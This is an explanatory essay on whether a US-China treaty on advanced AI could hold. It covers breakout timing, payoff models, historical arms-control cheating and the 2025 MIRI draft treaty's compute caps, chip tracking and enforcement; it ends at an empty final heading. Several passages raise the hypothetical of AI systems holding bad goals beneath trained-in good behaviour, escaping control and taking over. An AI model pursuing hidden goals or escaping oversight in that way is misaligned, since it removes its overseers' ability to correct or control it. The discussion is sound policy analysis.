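# Why the "win the race first" camp doubts that a treaty can bind China on advanced AI

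## The 2024 case for winning first and negotiating later

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and many people in the field expect AI to reach superintelligence, meaning it would be far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. They disagree about what the two governments should do before then. Those who hold the race-first view want a US-led coalition to secure a clear lead in AI and only then offer China a deal. The treaty-first view is that the major powers should agree on limits before anyone builds superintelligence. Much of the disagreement is about whether such an agreement could hold, given how much a government might gain by breaking it or never signing.

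Two essays from 2024 set out the race-first position. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team who had founded an investment firm focused on human-level AI, posted the 165-page *Situational Awareness* in June (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to start the AI company Anthropic (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series*), published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October.

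### Chips and export controls

Developers train and run AI on large numbers of specialised chips, whose processing power is known as compute. Unlike algorithms, which can leak in a conversation, chips are physical goods, and so few firms can perform the hardest steps in making them that governments can withhold them from a rival. Even the United States does not control the whole supply chain. It relies on Dutch lithography machines, which print the circuits, and on factories in Taiwan and elsewhere in East Asia, as Sebastian Mallaby pointed out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*.

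In October 2022 Washington began to use these choke points against China through export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making machines abroad. A year later it closed loopholes in the controls. The aim was to restrict Beijing's ability to buy and manufacture certain high-end chips, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

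The US has since loosened its export controls and then tightened them. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced an easing, which *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) contrasts with the earlier rules. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. On 16 November 2026 the bureau tightened the rules to stop Chinese developers from evading the controls by remotely using data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to ChinaTechNews's *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026). Trump was preparing for talks with Xi Jinping at the time, according to Outlook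 India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026).

Aschenbrenner approved of the controls but did not expect them to be enough. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, an older generation that he thought was good enough, and he estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B offered performance per dollar only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip. He expected the largest computing clusters to run short of electricity before chips, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. American labs guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal the algorithms or the finished models. A secure lead therefore required tighter security at the labs and new power plants at home, as well as denying chips to China.

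### The breakout argument

Aschenbrenner's doubt about treaties starts from a forecast about speed. In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he supposes that AI becomes able to do the work of an AI researcher, so a lab could run perhaps 100 million copies in place of a few hundred people. He claims this would make algorithmic progress ten times faster, rather than a million times, because experiments need compute and compute would stay scarce. A decade of progress would then fit into a year, so he thinks the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take less than a year.

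Aschenbrenner's next premise is that a short lead in AI could give a decisive military advantage. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition needed 100 hours of ground combat to beat an Iraqi army of similar size that had had time to dig in. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks; Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. If superintelligence compresses decades of weapons research into a few years, he argues, a lead of one to three years in AI could matter as much, and might even let the leader find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces. If the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence is fast enough, he thinks it plausible that a lead of months would be decisive.

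Neither Washington nor Beijing will accept serious limits on AI unless it believes that AI is extraordinarily powerful. But a government that believes this also believes that falling a few months behind could leave it behind for good. The belief that would lead it to negotiate is therefore also its strongest motive to cheat, and it knows that the other side has the same motive. Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" because of this danger of breakout, in which one side suddenly exceeds the agreed limits, openly or secretly, to gain a decisive lead. He limits the claim to a tight race and the early phase around superintelligence, and his fallback position is that the odds of a good enough agreement are slim.

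Most of the reasoning is in a footnote that compares two kinds of arms control. The agreements of the 1980s cut nuclear arsenals substantially but left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, enough for either to destroy the other. If one had cheated and rushed to build more, mutual destruction would still have been assured, and a third country that built a few bombs could not have overpowered either of them. The arrangement was stable because there was little to gain by cheating.

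Aschenbrenner argues that arms control is unstable when the parties disarm almost completely or set limits while the technology is changing fast, because a state that starts a crash programme can then threaten to overmatch everyone else. He writes that zero nuclear weapons would be unstable for this reason, and that the arms limits after the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty, made matters less stable because they came in a fast-moving period. He thinks AI has the same problem. If a few months' lead gives a decisive advantage, a treaty-breaker or an upstart outside the treaty could gain a huge edge from a secret programme, and the temptation would be too great for any arrangement to last.

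The worry about eliminating nuclear weapons is much older than the essay. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) examined a proposed remedy with roots in the first years of the nuclear age. Under "weaponless deterrence", states that have given up their bombs rely on their ability to rebuild them to discourage anyone from breaking out. This can work only if the others can rebuild in time.

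### The timing condition

Aschenbrenner gives no formula, but his argument amounts to a condition on three lengths of time. An agreement holds only if

detection time + response time < breakout time

where detection time runs from the start of the cheating until the other side knows of it, response time runs from then until the other side has done something that cancels the gain, and breakout time is how long the cheat needs to reach a decisive lead. The figures below are illustrative and serve only to show how the condition behaves.

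| Illustrative case (months) | Detection | Response | Sum | Breakout | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of warheads on each side | 12 | 24 | 36 | 120 | Yes |
| AI, slow detection | 4 | 6 | 10 | 9 | No |
| AI, fast detection | 1 | 6 | 7 | 9 | Yes |
| AI, fast detection and faster progress | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | No |

In the second row, the victim learns of the cheating after four months, needs six more to restart its own programme and catch up, and is a month too late. Better monitoring makes the agreement workable in the third row but not in the last, where the response alone would take as long as the breakout even if the victim detected the breach at once.

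Long before anyone applied the point to AI, Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle 1960) that detection deters a would-be violator only if the consequences seem likely to outweigh the gain. Those consequences may range from the displeasure of world opinion to military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, or go further. If superintelligence is as decisive as Aschenbrenner believes, world opinion would count for very little, and only restoration or something stronger would deter a violator.

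*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) formalizes this condition in a model of two countries that have paused AI development. The window for a useful response is the time a cheating country needs to catch up with the leader, minus the time the other country needs to restart development. Detecting cheating within that window helps only if the response restores what was at stake. The model adds a complication that Aschenbrenner did not discuss. During the pause, the visible gap in capability stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips, so the time needed for a breakout shrinks. An agreement that is safe when signed can therefore become unsafe years later, even if the same country still appears to be ahead.

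The strength of the breakout argument therefore depends on quantities that nobody had measured in 2024. Aschenbrenner allows that the last tenth of a researcher's job may prove hard to automate, which could delay the explosion by a couple of years. That delay makes little difference to a forecast for the decade, but it could make a very large difference to the timing condition if it falls after the cheating has begun, because 24 extra months of breakout time would turn every "No" in the table into a "Yes". His picture of a secret crash programme is also somewhat hard to reconcile with his estimate that the largest cluster will draw 100 gigawatts, which would be difficult to hide. Cheating that relied on better algorithms and on chips already installed would be harder to detect.

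### A two-year lead, then a deal

Instead of a treaty among equals, Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies to hold what he calls a healthy lead, of about two years, partly for safety. He expects that developers will at times be unsure whether they can control their newest systems, and thinks they should then stop for, say, six months, or turn much of their compute over to safety research. An alliance that is 24 months ahead can pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead. With a lead of two months, the same pause would put it four months behind, and he predicts that the United States would not pause at all in that position.

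Aschenbrenner would make the offer to China once it is clear that the United States will win. Beijing would then know that it could not win and that a deal was its only option. He also wants the offer to forestall a desperate attempt at sabotage, because the speed of AI progress that undermines a treaty also makes the race dangerous. In another footnote, he describes a limited window before the leader pulls away irreversibly, in which the others will have a big incentive to disable its computing clusters.

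He gives the terms briefly in the chapter on China and more fully in *IV. The Project*, which describes two groups of partners. Close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would pool their resources with the United States, as Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to do with their atomic programmes in the secret Quebec Agreement. A broader group, including non-democracies, would receive a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a commitment that the coalition would not use it offensively against them. China would also get a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs. In return, these states would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy and accept restrictions on applications with military uses.

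The precedent is the nuclear bargain, in which the United States offered help with peaceful atomic energy in exchange for a nonproliferation regime backed by American military power. Aschenbrenner calls this "the only path that’s been shown to work". The parallel fits small and middling states better than China. The Soviet Union, the chief American rival of that period, tested its own bomb in 1949 and later joined the nonproliferation treaty as a recognised nuclear power, so the regime never required it to accept an American monopoly.

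### Amodei's entente

Amodei arrives at a similar plan from a different starting point. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to inherently favour democracy or peace, and he fears what authoritarian governments could do with it, both abroad and to their own citizens. He therefore thinks democracies should be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. His "current guess" at how to do this is an "entente strategy", a name he takes from a then forthcoming RAND paper.

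A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits (the carrot) to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. As more of the world joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off taking the same bargain and giving up the contest. He says success might bring an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War, but he warns that this would be very difficult to achieve.

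He compares the carrot to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's address to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) recounts how Eisenhower used America's lead in nuclear technology to commit to promoting the technology's good uses and reducing its dangers. The paper draws on the same speech for a plan in which the United States and its allies lead in AI.

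In the passage on the entente, Amodei does not claim that an arms control treaty would fail, and he makes no timing argument that would imply it. He does not even share the forecast behind Aschenbrenner's short breakout time. In a note, he grants that AI will probably help to build better AI, but he expects the effect to be smaller than readers might imagine, because factors other than intelligence will come to limit progress. A reader could therefore accept the whole entente proposal and still believe that a treaty with China would hold.

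### Incentives and distrust of the Communist Party

Aschenbrenner objects to the Chinese Communist Party's internment of a million Uyghurs, its crushing of Hong Kong, its mass surveillance and its threat to Taiwan. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, because robot soldiers and police would never rebel. In *V. Parting Thoughts* he concludes that America must lead and cannot "simply 'pause'". His objections to the Party are reasons for wanting America to win, separate from his argument that a treaty would break down. He also admits that he does not know the Party's intentions and that it might behave responsibly.

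The two arguments depend on different facts. If China were a friendly democracy, the argument from the Party's character would no longer apply, but a breakout would take no longer and would still be tempting. Aschenbrenner would still want America to win if the Party stayed as it is and a breakout took ten years, but a treaty could then be stable by his own account of the 1980s, when the other signatory was the Soviet Union.

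His wording also applies to both governments, since he writes that "both the CCP and USG" would see predominance at stake. Washington may have the weaker motive to sign because it is ahead. An article in War on the Rocks on a scheme for declaring and monitoring large AI computations describes the case for mutual warning as plausible as long as neither state expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a large enough lead is decisive, warning weakens the leader's advantage, so the leader would have no incentive to take part, though a country that expects to fall behind may welcome the scheme.

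## Would either side keep a bargain? The dispute of late 2024 and early 2025

Within days of Amodei's essay, Max Tegmark attacked the entente in *The Hopium Wars*. Tegmark is an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of powerful technologies. He wrote that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he called the race to build AI that matches people at essentially all mental work a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes.

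Tegmark's argument rests on a forecast that developers will build smarter-than-human AI before anyone knows how to control it. His research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, and he thinks a solution is highly unlikely to be found in time if companies keep scaling up. He argues that most of what they call alignment trains a model not to say bad things, which is different from training it not to have bad goals. He adds that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with him that such AI could take over, and merely predict that they will not lose control.

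If Tegmark is right, a government has a selfish reason to hold back. Countries set safety standards for drugs and aircraft to protect their own people, and he wants the United States and China to do the same for AI. Companies could freely develop "tool AI", systems that people can control. Before building anything more general, they would have to give a numerical guarantee of safety, as reactor designers do when they show that the risk of a meltdown is below 0.0001% a year. Once both countries had such rules, they would have reason to harmonise them and press everyone else to follow.

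But American standards would not protect Americans from a system that escaped in China. Tegmark's plan works only if both governments reach the same view of the danger at about the same time. An early commenter on the essay thought the real disagreement was over whether loss of control is a worse risk than permanent authoritarian rule. A government that fears its rival's victory more than loss of control could accept much of Tegmark's argument and still race.

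### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to avoid relying on Tegmark's forecast by reasoning from the race-first camp's own assumptions. The first is Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. This would require capability to jump very quickly, since rivals could match or stop a gradual advance, and the new system would have to defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments know superintelligence would be decisive, act rationally and put their own survival first.

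Such a government would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories while it still could, with cyberweapons or conventional strikes that it hoped would not start a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the United States to escape this danger:

- China does not understand what is at stake. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
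- China does not know how far the American project has got. They think a project of this size would be too hard to hide.
- China believes it can still win. But then the race is so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Racing also makes it harder to keep control of the AI. A system that can overpower every army could destroy the country that built it if it escapes, and the sudden jump in capability that makes it decisive leaves little time to develop controls. Katzke and Futerman do not say how likely this is. They also argue that the few people in charge of such a system could use it against their own country's institutions, so an American victory might end American democracy.

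The danger of war is the strongest objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, because he also expects the losing side to be tempted to disable the leader's computing clusters. The objection about democracy is weaker against someone who thinks the alternative is a Chinese victory, which would concentrate power at least as much.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, not the prisoner's dilemma many people assume. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will.

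### When restraint pays

The difference comes down to one number, the value of racing while the other side holds back. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| One government's choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 (trust dilemma) or 5 (prisoner's dilemma) | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average. If racing alone gives 3, racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. If racing alone gives 5, racing is worth 1 + 4*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any *p*, so restraint is never the better choice without verification.

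Verification changes the second case, in which the other side is holding back. Suppose the other side has probability *d* of catching cheating soon enough to start racing too. Cheating then gives 1 if caught in time and 5 otherwise, or 5 − 4*d* on average. That is less than the 4 from holding back once *d* exceeds one quarter. So the checks can be far from perfect, as Katzke and Futerman say, but they must work in time, because cheating that is caught too late still gives 5.

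Their table gives a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing. It appears to swap the two payoffs for when one state races and the other holds back, because as printed a state would do better to hold back even against a racer, which contradicts the text. With those two numbers corrected, a state does better to hold back whenever the chance that the other side will do the same is above one ninth. That explains why they worry so little about verification and think a treaty would need hardly any enforcement. The threshold is low because they assume that racing alone is worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint.

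The value of racing alone depends largely on the danger of losing control. Suppose winning alone gives 6 if the winner keeps control of its AI and 0 if it does not, with the other payoffs unchanged. A government that puts the chance of losing control at one half values racing alone at 3 and is in a trust dilemma, while one that puts it at one sixth values racing alone at 5 and is in a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma changes from one kind to the other at one third. The two governments may also disagree about the chance. If Washington puts it at one half and Beijing at one sixth, Beijing will race unless someone can catch it, and Washington, knowing this, will race too.

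Katzke and Futerman admit that a rational government may take a terrible risk. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If Washington regards a Chinese victory as no better than extinction, it will choose to build superintelligence.

### Amodei's answer

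In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems on some tasks and cost less to train. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that export controls now mattered more, though some people had concluded from R1 that they had failed. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to need millions of chips, and to arrive most probably in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, the world would be "bipolar", and even if the two sides began with equal AI, China might take a commanding lead because it could direct more talent and money to military uses. If it could not, the United States and its allies would lead alone for a time, and might make that lead last because AI helps to build better AI. This position was closer to Aschenbrenner's than Amodei's had been the previous October, when he played down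 how much AI would speed up its own development.

Amodei thought smugglers could hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion worth. He was defending export controls, but his point also supports the treaty-first side. If a million chips are hard to smuggle, a forbidden project that needs that many should be hard to conceal, at least until the chips are in the country.

In a February interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, he argued that American companies can trust each other to follow a safety rule because one law binds them all, but he saw "Hobbesian international anarchy" between the United States and China. He was "relatively skeptical" of cooperation but thought governments should try it, and he guessed that treaties or shared goals might make things 10% safer. He had heard that Chinese officials showed little interest when an American delegation raised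 AI safety.

Amodei said that truly convincing evidence that AI endangered civilisation might change this, but that the existing arguments were nowhere near strong enough to make two rival superpowers stop. He told people who want a pause to make producing this evidence their "number one task". In the payoff table's terms, he thought both governments were in a prisoner's dilemma in early 2025 and that proof of danger could move them out of it. Tegmark thought the existing arguments were already strong enough.

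Until then Amodei, like Aschenbrenner, wanted a two-year lead, the largest he thought possible, with perhaps six months of it spent on safety. He did not want to crush China and doubted that trying to would work. He hoped to negotiate some form of international governance "from a place of strength", and meanwhile to let Chinese users rent AI for work such as drug development, with military requests blocked. Renting out AI this way would avoid one weakness of Atoms for Peace, whose technology and trained staff sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. But the plan does not deal with Katzke and Futerman's first danger, since Beijing would have to endure two years of inferiority without attacking the project.

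When Schneider offered China's climate policy as a hopeful precedent, Amodei replied that China had not always kept its climate commitments. He described its record as "some mix of yes and no" and said he would expect much the same with AI. Arms agreements are a closer comparison than climate.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships and battlecruisers, scrap many of those they had, and keep their fleets to fixed tonnage ratios. Japan was allowed three tons for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. The treaty had no inspectors. The parties told each other what they were building, and battleships are hard to hide.

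This worked for some years. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, records that navies scrapped ships "precisely as the treaty directed". Later, Italy understated the size of its new battleships, which were more than 5,000 tons over the limit. Japan openly gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would leave, walked out of the talks on a successor treaty in January 1936, and was free of the limits at the end of that year.

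The race-first camp can find support here, since American strength brought Japan to terms. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) shows that Japan accepted the lower ratio because its naval leaders knew they could not outbuild American shipyards. But the terms enraged a faction of the Japanese navy, which pushed treaty supporters out of influential posts, and by 1935 Japan would accept nothing less than parity. Aschenbrenner's offer to China would also depend on China's lasting inferiority, and much more than naval tonnage would be at stake.

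Costlow also finds that the competition moved to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, and that the American Congress was slow to pay for ships even within the limits. An AI treaty that capped training runs could likewise shift competition to algorithms or to military uses of existing models. AI differs most in speed. Japan's notice gave the others two years' warning, and battleships took years to build. If a breakout in AI takes nine months, a party could lawfully give notice and win before half of a two-year notice period had passed, unless it kept to the limits during that period.

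### Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention

The convention, signed in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A British draft had included on-site checks, but according to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, the text that the superpowers negotiated left them out. At the end of 1971, before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union was in breach from the day the convention took effect in 1975.

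The Soviet cheating was extensive. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US House of Representatives, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Defectors exposed the programme, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. According to *Nuclear blindness*, the American and British governments were still challenging Russia about it in 1993.

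This case supports the doubters better than any other, because a great power signed with the intention of cheating and got away with it for more than 15 years. The Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage, since the United States still had its nuclear weapons, but on Aschenbrenner's assumptions a much shorter deception in AI would be fatal. However, the convention had no inspections, so the case is not evidence of how Moscow would have behaved under them. A germ laboratory is also much easier to hide than a giant computing cluster, though perhaps no easier to hide than better algorithms running on existing chips.

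Getting inspections into a treaty is difficult in itself. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. That summer the two sides settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests.

### China's record

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, doubt Beijing more bluntly than Amodei ever did. They write that China wants AI arms control because it "intends to cheat" while American courts make American companies obey, and they support this with China's conduct under trade agreements and with German and Soviet precedents. They also think China is behind in AI and would gain from anything that slowed the leader. That could equally be a reason for China to comply. Japan's navy minister privately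 valued the 1922 naval ratio because it constrained the Americans, and Japan kept to the battleship limits for years.

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as one of five recognised nuclear powers. It could keep its arsenal but promised not to help other countries get the bomb. International inspectors concentrate on countries without nuclear weapons, so it was mostly American intelligence that watched what China exported. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, a component of the centrifuges that enrich uranium, for a laboratory that no inspector could enter. Washington threatened sanctions. In May 1996 Beijing promised to give no more help to uninspected facilities, and it then tightened its export rules. It joined the main group of nuclear suppliers in 2004 but later built more reactors in Pakistan than the United States thought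 the group's rules allowed. China said an older contract covered them.

So China's behaviour improved when another government caught a breach and could penalize it, and Beijing interpreted the rules loosely in its own favour. This is only slightly encouraging for a verified AI treaty, because the nuclear treaty limited China's exports but not its own weapons.

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to benefit its companies. The agreement set up regular meetings between officials but did not provide for inspections. The security firm FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China was well outside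 the agreement's terms. The following month American prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, but Beijing denied the accusations.

This precedent is worse for the treaty-first side, and in some ways closer to AI. The forbidden activity was secret, cheap and useful, and investigators took months or years to establish who was responsible. But the agreement was a short political statement with no agreed penalty, and relations had deteriorated into a trade war by 2018. It is hard to tell how much the agreement contributed to the early fall in theft, or how much the trade war contributed to the later theft.

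### American withdrawals

Dodge and Hochberg treat the United States as the party that would be stuck with its promises. American law does bind American companies while a treaty is in force, but presidents have repeatedly taken the country out of arms agreements:

- **Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972).** It limited defences against nuclear missiles. George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001 because he wanted to build such defences, and did not rest the decision on Russian cheating.
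- **Iran nuclear deal (2015).** Donald Trump left this political agreement in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits.
- **Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987).** Trump withdrew in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. The accusation dated from 2014, so five years passed between the public charge and the American exit.
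- **Open Skies Treaty (1992).** It allowed its members to fly unarmed observation flights over each other's territory. The United States left in 2020, again alleging Russian violations.

The United States has also turned down verification. In 2001 it withdrew its support for a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it thought the protocol would give a false impression that anyone could verify the ban, according to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*.

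Two of these withdrawals followed alleged Russian violations, and leaving because the other side cheats does not make a party unreliable. The missile defence treaty and the Iran deal are harder to excuse from Beijing's point of view, because in both cases a new president left a predecessor's agreement without a finding that the other side had broken it. The withdrawals were all public, so the other parties had time to respond. An AI treaty would need a notice period longer than the time the remaining party needs to restart its own programme, and the departing party would have to respect the limits until that period ended. Even then China would be taking a risk, because a United States with far more chips could leave with proper notice and still win the race that followed.

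## Catching cheats and deterring outsiders: the treaty designs of 2025

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The draft makes it hard to leave and then race. A party would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues found little precedent for such a condition.

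An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A technical body under it would track chips and monitor training. In an emergency, its director could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

### Limits on training and research

The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the chips perform:

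- **Above 10²⁴ operations:** no one may train a new model.
- **Above 10²³:** no one may give further training to a model that existed before the treaty.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- **Below 10²²:** developers need no permission.

The ceiling is lower than the amount of computation companies had already used to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

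A cap on computation would not work for long if algorithms kept improving. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that needs 100,000 top chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on more efficient general-purpose training, better AI chips, and training spread across many small sites. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

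American and Chinese officials would police the research ban by interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. They admit that a handful of people working on a different approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

They also concede that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI, forgo useful technology, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is more dangerous. For the race-first camp, losing the lead is the worst drawback, because Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect to use that lead in bargaining. An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International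 Agreements About AI Development* (2025), even allowed that cooperation might be unnecessary if export controls and very strong security around finished models preserved the lead.

### Finding the chips

The draft counts chips in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared facility open to inspectors. The treaty text allows 120 days for this, although an appendix gives two years as the expected time for the smallest clusters.

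The table gives the draft's figures for how quickly a cluster could reach the ceiling and how easily others could find the cluster. The column for 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the ceiling, scales up the same figures.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ | Could others find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Yes, from its size and power use |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Probably |
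| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | With difficulty |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | With great difficulty |

The hardest secret project to catch would therefore be one that tested better algorithms on 1,000 chips or fewer. The problem with an open breach is speed, because a declared cluster of 100,000 chips could pass the ceiling in an afternoon. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping chips in use shortens the breakout time, and that a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild the chips and factories if the parties dismantled them. Their design keeps the chips so that people can still use AI, and relies on a fast response to a breach instead.

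Much of the checking could start now. Satellites can spot large data centres and the power lines that feed them. Sales records show who bought chips, and inspectors can confirm that a machine is switched off. Inspectors can also connect chips with slow cables, so that a cluster can run a finished model but can't train a large new one with the algorithms of 2025. New chips are easier to track than old ones because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Taiwan could not easily sign as a state, so the draft suggests an arrangement like the one it already has for nuclear inspections.

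Other methods need more work:

- **Controls built into chips.** These would report or limit what a chip does without an inspector present. The draft adopts a 2024 estimate of two to five years to make them resist tampering by a state, and Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since.
- **Cryptographic proofs.** In principle a developer could prove what a computation did without revealing the model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that the existing proof systems they reviewed do not hide the model's architecture, which companies guard closely.
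- **Checks on what finished models are doing.** In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. AI now does a growing share of the leading labs' research, so inspectors would also need to know what the permitted models were working on. The draft leaves open whether they could.

China may also have many chips that sellers' records would not reveal. The draft estimates that smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into the country. At the draft's price per chip, these would be worth $3 billion to $31 billion, whereas Amodei had thought smugglers would struggle to hide $10 billion worth.

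If a government suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto any inspection on their own territory. The clause is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is stricter because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop it. Even so, no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Under the MIRI draft, Washington and Beijing would have to rely on their own spies and on whistleblowers, to whom the treaty offers asylum.

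### From refusing chips to using force

The draft sets out what would happen to a country that stayed outside or broke the rules.

| Measure | Target | Who acts | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sell chips and chip-making machines | Non-party | All parties | Only that it has not joined |
| Demand an explanation within five days, then inspect | Suspected party | Any party asks; the Council approves inspections | Credible information |
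| Impose extra monitoring, take away chips, call for sanctions | Violator | The Council, by consensus | A finding that it broke the treaty |
| Impose sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans; appeal to the UN Security Council | Either | Individual parties | No fixed standard |
| Sabotage projects, seize chips or attack data centres | Either | Any party, alone if necessary | Credible evidence of work towards superintelligence |

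Refusing chips to non-parties is also meant to attract members, because countries that join could buy chips and use them under supervision. Non-parties could still rent supervised chips abroad, though Scher and colleagues say the coalition could block this too.

The draft allows force only as a last resort, except in an emergency. It presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an attacker would need to show only that a forbidden training run was under way, not what the other government intended. The attacker would then have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop.

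The other parties' promise not to retaliate does not bind a non-party. The Council reviews every attack afterwards, again by consensus, so it could not condemn the United States or China without that country's agreement. Enforcement against either country would depend on whether the other was prepared to attack.

### Sabotage without a treaty

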